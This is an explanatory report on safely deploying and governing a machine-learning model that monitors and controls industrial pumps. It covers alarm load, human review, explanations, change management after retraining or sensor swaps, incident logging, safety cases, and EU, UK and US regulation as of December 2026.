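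Ignoring alarms can contribute to accidents. In 2009, a Washington Metro train hit another that the track sensors had failed to detect, killing nine people. 6abc reported that the signalling system had been failing to recognise trains 3,000 times a week. According to The Washington Times (2010), investigators cited thousands of alarms that employees regularly ignored.

#### Eight leak alarms in one night

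The most detailed account is the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's report on an oil pipeline leak off California, *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024). At 4:10 p.m. on October 1, 2021, the pipeline's leak-detection software raised the first of eight alarms. The controllers treated them as false and repeatedly stopped and restarted the pumps over the next 14 hours. About 588 barrels of oil escaped, causing an estimated $160 million in damage. The report explains why two experienced controllers mistook the alarms for false ones.

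The pipeline often lost contact with the shore, including several times that day. The day controller assumed that the leak alarm had the same cause, because "it happens to us all the time". A fault in a separator had also sent up to 100 times the normal amount of water into the pipeline, which gave the controllers another harmless explanation. The software placed the leak at the platform, where a crew member looked at the water and saw no oil. This seemed to confirm that the alarms were false.

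The software compared the volumes entering and leaving the pipe, and the NTSB does not describe it as a learned model. But the danger is the same for the pumps, because a distribution shift can produce false alarms and also give people a plausible reason to dismiss a real one.

### What alarm standards require

Process plants have had problems with alarm load for decades. The main standard is ISA-18.2, whose international counterpart is IEC 62682. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, covers the same subject. According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), the guide's December 2024 edition added material on remote sites. This makes the guide relevant to pumps spread over many locations.

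ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response (full wording in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*). exida's *Alarm Management* points out that a message meant for an engineer or maintenance technician does not qualify. Most of the pump model's alerts are therefore not alarms, and the company should keep them off the control room's alarm list, though it can still manage them with the same discipline it applies to alarms.

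Every alarm needs a defined response and enough time for the operator to carry it out, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. For a suspected worn bearing, the response might be "measure vibration at the housing within two days, and start the standby pump if it exceeds the limit". "Investigate" is too vague, because two technicians could do different things and both close the alert.

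The standards also set targets for the alarm rate. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood, which starts above ten alarms in ten minutes | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |
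| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | |

The first target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the result, so it allows 144 alarms a day. The pump model could meet this target even after the heatwave, with 104 alerts of which four or five are real. The company therefore needs its own limit, based on how many pumps the crew can inspect, and a target for the share of alerts that are real.

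Plants review their alarms through a process called rationalisation. A team from operations, maintenance and safety checks whether each alarm indicates something abnormal, whether anyone has to act on it, and whether another alarm already covers it. A quicker alternative is to fix the few alarms that go off most often. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends replaying the past month or year to see how a proposed change would have affected the alarm load, and putting every change through formal approval.

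#### What to add for a learned model

The reason for a conventional alarm is largely clear. If it sounds when a bearing passes 80 °C, the technician knows what to measure and can see how far the reading is over the limit. A learned model might flag a pump because its combination of readings is unusual, even though each reading is within its usual range. The technician cannot tell from an anomaly score of 0.93 what to check first.

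Each alert should show the readings that contributed most to it, the values the model expected, the operating conditions, and whether the pump is inside the operating envelope. It should also show how many of the last 50 similar alerts were real, which helps a technician decide how much effort the alert deserves. The company can calculate this number from closed work orders if technicians record what they found.

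The list of contributing readings can be wrong. On a public benchmark, M²AD's top-ranked sensor was among the true causes of a detected anomaly 81% of the time. In the other cases, a technician who checked only that sensor might find nothing and close a correct alert, much as the pipeline crew did at the platform. The defined response should therefore include a basic check of the whole pump.

The company also needs an alarm on the alert rate. If alerts jump from 24 to 104 in a day, a shift in the data is more likely than 80 new faults, and one engineer should look for a common cause before crews visit each pump. Crews should still inspect the most serious cases, since river grass can foul a whole site overnight. The team also has to review the alerts after every retraining, even if nobody has edited an alarm limit.

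### Whether a person can overrule the model

Companies often answer concerns about a model's mistakes by promising to keep a human in the loop. This protects the pumps only if that person can recognise a mistake and do something about it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained that this is hard because designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then has to do the hardest part of the job with little recent practice at the easier parts.

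A reviewer needs time, an independent measurement, authority and practice. The table applies these to two decisions.

| Need | Approving a repair | Taking back control of the reactor's cooling pump |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes per alert at 24 a day, under five at 104 | About three minutes |
| Independent measurement | A technician's reading from a portable meter | A thermometer that the model does not use |
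| Authority | The planner can reject the order without a manager's consent | The operator can switch to manual without calling anyone |
| Practice | The planner learns what crews found in past cases | The operator regularly runs the pump by hand |

Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has not been following the reactor cannot do that in three minutes, so the automatic fallback has to act first. Watching the screen continuously would not solve the problem, because experiments Bainbridge cites show that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

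If a company installs a model because it judges pumps better than people do, it is unclear how a person can judge the model. Bainbridge called this task impossible, but it becomes possible when the reviewer can measure the pump independently instead of checking the model's reasoning. Suppose a portable vibration meter confirms 95% of real faults and clears 90% of false alerts, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. Keeping only the alerts the meter confirms raises the share that are real faults from 18% to 68%, or from 4% to 30% after the heatwave.

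The built-in readings may not be enough, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the model speeds up a pump as debris builds up, the flow will look normal until the pump reaches full speed and can't compensate any further.

The ENEOS operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the model had the authority to do so but were unsure of it. Even a planner who knows they can reject orders will soon approve everything if their manager criticises them whenever they reject an order that later proves necessary, but never when they approve a needless one. The company should judge each decision by the information available at the time.

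The pipeline controllers had hours to act, and their written procedure was to shut down if the software indicated a leak. They calculated by hand that the pipeline was losing 16 to 20 barrels an hour. But they had no simulator practice and no formal training on the leak-detection system, and the NTSB attributed their response mainly to insufficient training. Even experienced controllers need to practise for rare events, since one of these had more than 43 years of experience in offshore production.

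Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. No simulator can cover unknown faults, so the training should teach general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. People may need more of this training as the automation gets better. The company should not expect much from a single lesson, though. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an exercise in debugging an AI system did not improve people's estimates of its performance or their judgement of when to rely on it.

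The company can test its reviewers with old cases whose outcomes are known, including some that the model got wrong. It should do this away from live work. Bainbridge warned that deliberately adding failures to a working system would make operators distrust it.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Suppliers often offer explanations as the remedy, but the evidence is mixed. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked Siemens factory workers to check 200 images each of electronic products for defects. One group saw only an AI score for each image, while the other also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect. The same team ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists and chest X-rays.

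| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Factory workers: correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Radiologists: wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Radiologists: correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |

The heatmaps helped both groups accept correct predictions, but only the factory workers became better at catching wrong ones. A likely reason is that the workers had a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were judging, so they could check the area the heatmap highlighted and see whether a component was missing. Looking again at a shadow on an X-ray is less likely to show whether the prediction is right.

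In the factory, adding a person could also make decisions worse. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and defective products) of 95.6%. Workers who saw only the AI's score reached 88.6%, partly because they overruled correct predictions. Workers who also saw heatmaps reached 96.3%, slightly better than the AI alone.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found over-trust in a different task. They asked 240 people without professional expertise to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected only 40.0% of the wrong advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them. Explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad, but they made people follow correct advice more often, so overall accuracy rose a little.

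The team also showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the separate assessments. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. A pump display that shows "vibration and current models agree" could have the same effect, especially if the supplier trained both models on the same records.

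Used-car buyers are not maintenance technicians, and they received no feedback that might have taught them when to doubt the AI. Still, the two studies suggest that an explanation is most useful when it leads to something the person can check. An alert that reads "Outer-ring wear suspected, measure here" is better than a paragraph about why the model is confident. The sensor charts from the rolling-mill study might also show technicians what to check.

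### Contesting a score

The false-alarm arithmetic also applies to people. If five of a fleet's 1,000 drivers are dangerous, and a score has the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the pump example, about 20 of the 24 drivers it flags have done nothing wrong. A driver can lose pay over a false alert, as Amazon's van drivers said they did. The driver may also know something the camera missed.

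A fleet should therefore show the driver the event, the footage and the rule before the score affects pay, and hold any penalty until it has decided any appeal. The reviewer should watch the footage before seeing the model's label, because the label may influence their judgement. The reviewer also needs the power to restore lost pay and send a bad rule back for correction. If the software detects a sign that isn't there, the fleet should correct the record of everyone who drove that road, including those who never complained.

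Few appeals do not show that the score is accurate. Suppose the cameras record 1,000 events, of which 200 are false. If drivers appeal 20 events and win 15 of those appeals, 185 false events remain on record. Many drivers will not spend half an hour contesting the loss of a few dollars, and some will worry about annoying the manager. To measure the error rate, the fleet operator has to review a random sample of all events, including those nobody appealed.

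Technicians need similar protection. When the model orders a repair and the technician finds a sound bearing, the work order should have a "no fault found" option that does not count against the technician's performance. Otherwise the easiest way to close the order is to replace the bearing, which wastes a good part and records the model's mistake as a success. If a technician's findings keep conflicting with the model's output for the same pump, the company should have a second person open it up and should tell the technician and the supplier the result.

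## Keeping approval valid after repairs, updates and incidents

If technicians keep finding sound bearings in pumps the model flagged, the company will want the supplier to correct the model, but its approval covered only the earlier version. Ordinary plant work can also invalidate the approval, because an overhaul or a new sensor changes the readings even if the software stays the same. Plants handle these changes through management of change, a formal review that they require before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures.

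### Which changes reopen the approval

OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, has required management of change since 1992 at plants that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals. Its rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. This exemption works well for a gasket but is riskier for a sensor that feeds a learned model, because nobody wrote down everything about the sensor that the model depends on. Training fitted the model to the old sensor's whole signal, including its noise and its response at frequencies the specification doesn't cover.

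*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, recommends an impact analysis for every change that could affect safety. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the system's physical authority or core behaviour may need a new evaluation. For the pumps, the review could start from this list:

| Trigger | What may no longer be true | Evidence to renew |
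|---|---|---|
| Sensor replacement | Readings mean what they meant in training | Readings from both sensors side by side, and past faults replayed with the measured difference |
| Overhaul | The pump's healthy readings match its history | An inspection, then a new baseline and a check of the alarm threshold |
| New product | Loads stay within the operating envelope | Coverage of the new combinations, and a new switching temperature for the reactor's fallback |
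| New site | Equipment and weather resemble those in the tests | Results from held-out sites, a silent trial and a test of the fallback across the site |
| Retraining | All earlier test results | The full set of test cases for each equipment group, a new FMEA and a staged release |
| Supplier update | Unknown until the supplier describes it | Old readings replayed through both versions, and the evidence for retraining if the model has changed |

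After an overhaul, the inspection has to come before the new baseline, so that the model does not learn a misaligned shaft as normal.

The review also has to be quick for routine work, or crews will be tempted to avoid it. The company could approve some changes in advance, such as fitting an identical sensor and checking its calibration.

### A vibration sensor of another make

Suppose a manufacturer stops making the pumps' vibration sensor, and a crew fits a different brand to one pump. Both sensors' data sheets list the same sensitivity, and the displayed overall vibration falls by only 3%. Most plants would probably treat this as a replacement in kind.

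An engineer mounts both sensors on the pump and compares their signals by frequency. At low frequencies, where most of the vibration occurs, the old sensor reads 2.00 g and the new one 1.98 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). Between 2 and 5 kilohertz, the old sensor reads 0.50 g and the new one only 0.30 g. The overall level hides this difference because it combines the squares of the two readings:

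$$\sqrt{2.00^2+0.50^2}\approx 2.06, \qquad \sqrt{1.98^2+0.30^2}\approx 2.00.$$

Early bearing damage shows up mainly in the higher band. If the model flags a bearing when that band reads 0.80 g, the true vibration must now reach 1.33 g to trigger the flag. If the vibration doubles every ten days as the bearing wears, the alert comes about a week late. A monitor that looks only for rising residuals would miss the problem, because the new sensor makes every bearing look healthier.

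The review would then go as follows:

1. The technician records the new make on the work order. This takes the pump outside the operating envelope, so the model loses control of it and fixed alarm limits take over.
2. The company replays 24 confirmed bearing faults with the higher band reduced by 40%, and the model catches 12 instead of 18.
3. The supplier adds a correction that multiplies the higher band by 1.67. This also amplifies the new sensor's electrical noise, so the company repeats the test and includes healthy pumps to count false alarms.
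4. A technician runs several worn bearings on a test rig with the new sensor, because the replay includes only the differences that the engineer measured.
5. The company adds the sensor and its correction to the operating envelope. The model first raises alerts for the pump and regains control after a trial period.

The company should also replay its fouling cases. Fouling mainly affects current and temperature, but a single network may use vibration data for all its outputs, including those about fouling. The reactor trip remains approved because it does not use the vibration sensor.

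If the company later fits the same make of sensor to 200 more pumps, it does not have to repeat the rig test. Each pump still needs a short check, because a loosely mounted sensor also loses high frequencies.

### Why retraining is a design change

Unlike a repair, which restores a part to its original design, retraining creates a new design, even if the supplier keeps the product name and calls the update a fix. Suppose the supplier retrains the pump model to catch more bearing faults on type A pumps. The company tests the old and new versions on 100 past faults, about four years' worth.

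| Pumps | Faults | Old version caught | New version caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Type B | 20 | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 76 (76%) | 82 (82%) |

The new version is better on average but much worse on type B. Twenty faults is a small sample, but the company can compare how the two versions did on each fault. Suppose the new version missed six faults that the old one caught, and caught none that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur only about 3% of the time. The company could approve the new version for type A and keep the old one for type B.

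Rare faults are especially vulnerable to this. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) explains that new data have more influence on a retrained model when the original data set is small. If the supplier had five examples of a cage fault and adds ten from one site, most of what the model learns about cage faults will come from that site.

Retraining can also disrupt other software. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) mentions "undeclared consumers", programs that use a component's output without its developers knowing. For example, the purchasing department might have written a program that orders a bearing whenever a pump's health score falls below 70. If the retrained model gives every pump a slightly lower score, the program could order hundreds of bearings, even though the model ranks the pumps as well as before.

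### Releasing a new version

*Phorecaster365* (2026) is about pharmaceutical sales forecasting, but its release process would suit the pumps. Retraining produces a candidate model, and the current model stays in use while reviewers compare the two. They also compare the candidate with the fallback and look for important groups where the candidate does worse. The release record names the approver.

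#### A fixed regression set

A regression set is a collection of cases that every new version has to pass. For the pumps, it should contain confirmed faults and difficult healthy readings for each equipment group, and every case in which an earlier version made a serious error. The company should set a minimum score for each group before it sees the new version's scores.

The company can add cases to the set but should not quietly drop any. It should also withhold some cases from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the model to pass them. The set covers only past conditions, so a new motor or product needs new cases.

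#### Staged release

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a shared model version can cause correlated failures across robots or sites. Each new version should therefore go through the same stages as the first model: a silent trial, then control of 20 pumps, then 100, then the rest.

The first stage limits the damage but gives little evidence of safety. Twenty pumps running for 30 days provide 14,400 pump-hours. Under the zero-failure bound, a month with no dangerous failures is still compatible with a rate of one every 4,800 pump-hours, or about one every five hours across the whole fleet. The company may also need to keep some limits on the model until it has run through a summer.

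#### Returning to the last approved version

The pump company needs a fast way to switch back to the old version if the new one performs badly. *Phorecaster365* points out that saving the old model file is not enough, because the model also depends on matching input definitions and calibration. The company also has to save the alarm thresholds, unit conversions and sensor corrections, and practise switching back before it needs to.

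Returning to an old version of the model can be unsafe if the equipment has changed since its release. For example, if crews have since fitted 200 new vibration sensors to pumps, the old version may have no correction for their readings. The company should test the old version after each equipment change, or return those pumps to fixed alarm limits. Staff also have to review the work orders that the faulty version issued, because restoring the old software does not cancel them.

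#### Evidence from automated retraining

Some manufacturers automate much of this process. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes factory systems in which several candidate models compete each time the software retrains. When there was no check on operators' trust, they rejected 23% of the control policies that had passed the accuracy tests. Accuracy alone did not make a policy acceptable to operators, though they may have been wrong to reject those policies.

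The paper also reports no safety incidents attributed to machine learning in production since 2023. This record is encouraging, but it reflects the systems' five layers of safeguards as well as the retraining. It also depends on how well engineers could tell whether a model contributed to an incident.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to make sure someone follows up on each failure. A technician reports what happened, an engineer confirms it and finds the cause, and the responsible team corrects it. The case stays open until someone has checked that the correction works.

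After a model makes an error, the engineer has to reconstruct the decision from records because there is no broken part to examine, as there would be with a seized bearing. If the model slowed a healthy pump on a hot afternoon, the cause could be a bad reading, a condition outside the envelope, an error by the model in familiar conditions, or a fault in the software that delivered the command. Only some of these call for retraining. The company should repair the sensor if the reading was bad, and it may do better to restrict the model if the condition was unfamiliar.

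Because the pumps share a model, the engineer should search the whole fleet's log for similar readings, including cases where the wrong decision did no harm. To close the case, the company has to show that the corrected system handles the original readings properly and still passes the regression set.

#### What the log must contain

The log has to let an engineer rerun the decision. It should contain:

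- the readings as they arrived, with the time of measurement, the time of arrival and any gaps
- the versions of the model and the software that prepares its inputs, with all thresholds and corrections
- the make and version of each sensor, and the pump's configuration at the time
- the model's output, the command sent, any intervention by the safety layer, and what the pump then did
- what people did in response and what technicians later found

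If a model updates itself in use, the log also has to record the model's exact state at each decision, because nobody can reproduce an old answer with a model that has since changed.

The company can test the log by rerunning ten old decisions each month. If the outputs differ from the originals, the log is missing something. Storage space is rarely a good reason to leave data out. One value a minute from 30 sensors on each of 1,000 pumps takes about 126 gigabytes a year at eight bytes a value, though raw vibration signals would need more.

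### Reporting incidents to regulators

FRACAS helps one company learn from its failures. Other owners benefit only if somebody shares the results, and the legal duty to report varies widely between industries.

| Field | What triggers a report | Deadline | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation in the EU | Listed events that may pose a significant safety risk | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the organisation | Yes |
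| Workplaces in Great Britain, including process plants | Deaths, certain injuries and listed dangerous occurrences | Immediate notice, then a report within 10 days for the most serious events | Only the listed kinds |
| Automated driving in the US, under the June 2025 version of the federal order | Crashes while the system was in use or shortly before | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for many others | No |
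| High-risk AI in the EU, once those rules apply | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | No |

Aviation staff have to report some dangerous events that caused no harm, which provides the most useful information for preventing accidents. European law also protects them from punishment for most honest mistakes. A pump operator who stops a model just before a reactor overheats may have no comparable duty to tell a regulator. OSHA's process safety rule requires covered plants to investigate near misses that could have caused a catastrophic release, but the reports normally stay with the plant.

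The American driving order requires a company to report a qualifying crash if the automated system was active within the previous 30 seconds, whether or not the system caused it. This prevents a manufacturer from leaving out a crash because it blames the other driver. The pump company could take the same approach by investigating every overheated machine or unplanned stop that occurs within, say, an hour of a command from the model.

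None of these rules would cover an unnecessary bearing replacement that harmed nobody. An industry group could collect anonymised reports of such errors. Each report would give the model version, the conditions and the type of error, but not the site name.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

By this stage, the pump company has test results, service records, monitoring plans and logs. It can combine them into a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The argument starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each of those to evidence.

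Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of the argument that concerns a learned model. It has six stages:

| AMLAS stage | What the pump company has to show |
|---|---|
| Scoping | How the reactor's safety depends on the model, and in which conditions |
| Safety requirements | What the model must achieve, such as missing fewer than 10% of bearing faults in each group |
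| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements |
| Learning | That the supplier's training methods and design choices suit the task |
| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on pumps and sites it has not seen |
| Deployment | That the model still meets them in the plant, with working monitors and a fallback |

The argument also helps with management of change. The new vibration sensor doesn't change the safety requirements, but the claims about data, verification and deployment have to be checked again. If the company has linked every claim to its evidence, an engineer can find which tests to repeat. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends including version approval, the authority to roll back and incident reporting in the safety case, instead of treating them as paperwork to finish later.

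#### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence, so they are less likely to notice how it could fail. Leveson preferred to start an analysis by looking for ways the system could be unsafe.

The loss of a British military aircraft supports this objection. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. He recommended shorter documents focused on risk rather than abandoning the method. The pump company could also pay an engineer from outside the project to write the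 strongest case against approval.

The supplier of a private model holds most of the evidence for the data and learning stages, so the company may have to accept some claims without checking them. It should label these claims as assumptions and give the model less authority if the safety argument depends heavily on them. Several pieces of evidence can also have the same gap, for example if the held-out tests, the service record and the silent trial all cover only mild weather.

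AMLAS was also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use. It needs some adapting for a normal-behaviour model trained only on data from healthy pumps, and a model that keeps learning would need a new safety argument each time it changed.

### The law in December 2026

#### EU machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) will replace the current directive on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. Software that cannot learn or evolve is exempt from this requirement.

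It is unclear which rule applies to a model that learned during training but no longer changes. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, and that most machine-learning models in use are fixed in this way. The regulation's introduction can be read either way. It describes behaviour that evolves during a product's life, which suggests that fixed models are exempt from outside assessment. But it justifies that assessment partly by the systems' opacity and dependence on data, which fixed models share. A company that wants a learned model to trip a reactor should seek an outside assessment under either reading.

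The regulation also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it defines this more narrowly than an engineer would. The change must be one the manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A retrained model that misses half the faults on type B pumps might not meet this definition, even though the company should withdraw the model's approval.

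The manufacturer's original risk assessment has to cover the software updates the manufacturer foresees. If the pump company retrains the model and the result is a substantial modification, the pump company has to arrange the new assessment and may take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

In the European Union, a machine with software that performs safety functions must be able to keep records of its safety decisions for one year, and records of software versions and interventions for five. The EU intends these records only for showing authorities that the machine complies. The company needs its own, longer record of decisions, because it may take more than a year to discover a missed bearing fault.

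#### The EU AI Act's later dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including safety components in electricity supply and systems that evaluate workers, such as some that score drivers. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

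Machines follow a separate route. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by the August 2028 date, including rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until then, the general safety requirements of machinery law still apply.

The amended Act also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system used only to optimise performance or automate a task does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could not exclude the pump model at the reactor just by describing it as an energy-saving tool. It is harder to say whether the model's failure "would" endanger anyone when a separate trip protects the reactor. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples, but they date from May 2026, before the definition changed.

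Systems put on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. This could discourage safety improvements, since a supplier that retrains an old model to correct a fault might have to bring the whole product into compliance. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to describe retraining as maintenance.

Digital-rights campaigners object to the new arrangement. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that machinery law may address physical safety but was not designed for AI's effects on workers, such as monitoring and the pace of work. This is a reasonable concern where a model ranks technicians or assigns their jobs, but it matters less where a model only estimates bearing wear.

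#### Britain and the United States

Britain relies on existing workplace law. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in January 2026 HSE said any use of AI that affects health and safety at work requires a risk assessment, and controls that reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This approach covers new technology without new legislation, but the pump company has to work out which tests are sufficient.

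HSE plans to publish guidance on AI in 2026/27 and to consult on changes to Britain's incident-reporting rules. A simple change would be to ask in incident reports whether an automated system controlled the equipment involved and, if so, which version. HSE's review of about 250 uses of AI already includes maintenance systems and the control of process plant, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*.

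American rules depend on the sector. OSHA's management-of-change rule applies to covered chemical plants whether or not a change involves AI. The nuclear regulator's strategic plan and the guidance from CISA and its partners, both described earlier, set no binding requirements. The highway safety regulator kept its crash-reporting order in 2025 but relaxed some of its requirements.

The Food and Drug Administration has a useful approach to planned updates, although it regulates medical devices. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make to a model, the tests for each change and an assessment of the risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The pump company could put a similar plan in its supply contract. For example, the contract could let the supplier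 retrain the model on new bearing faults as long as every equipment group still met its minimum result, but require a new approval to add an input or cover another type of pump.
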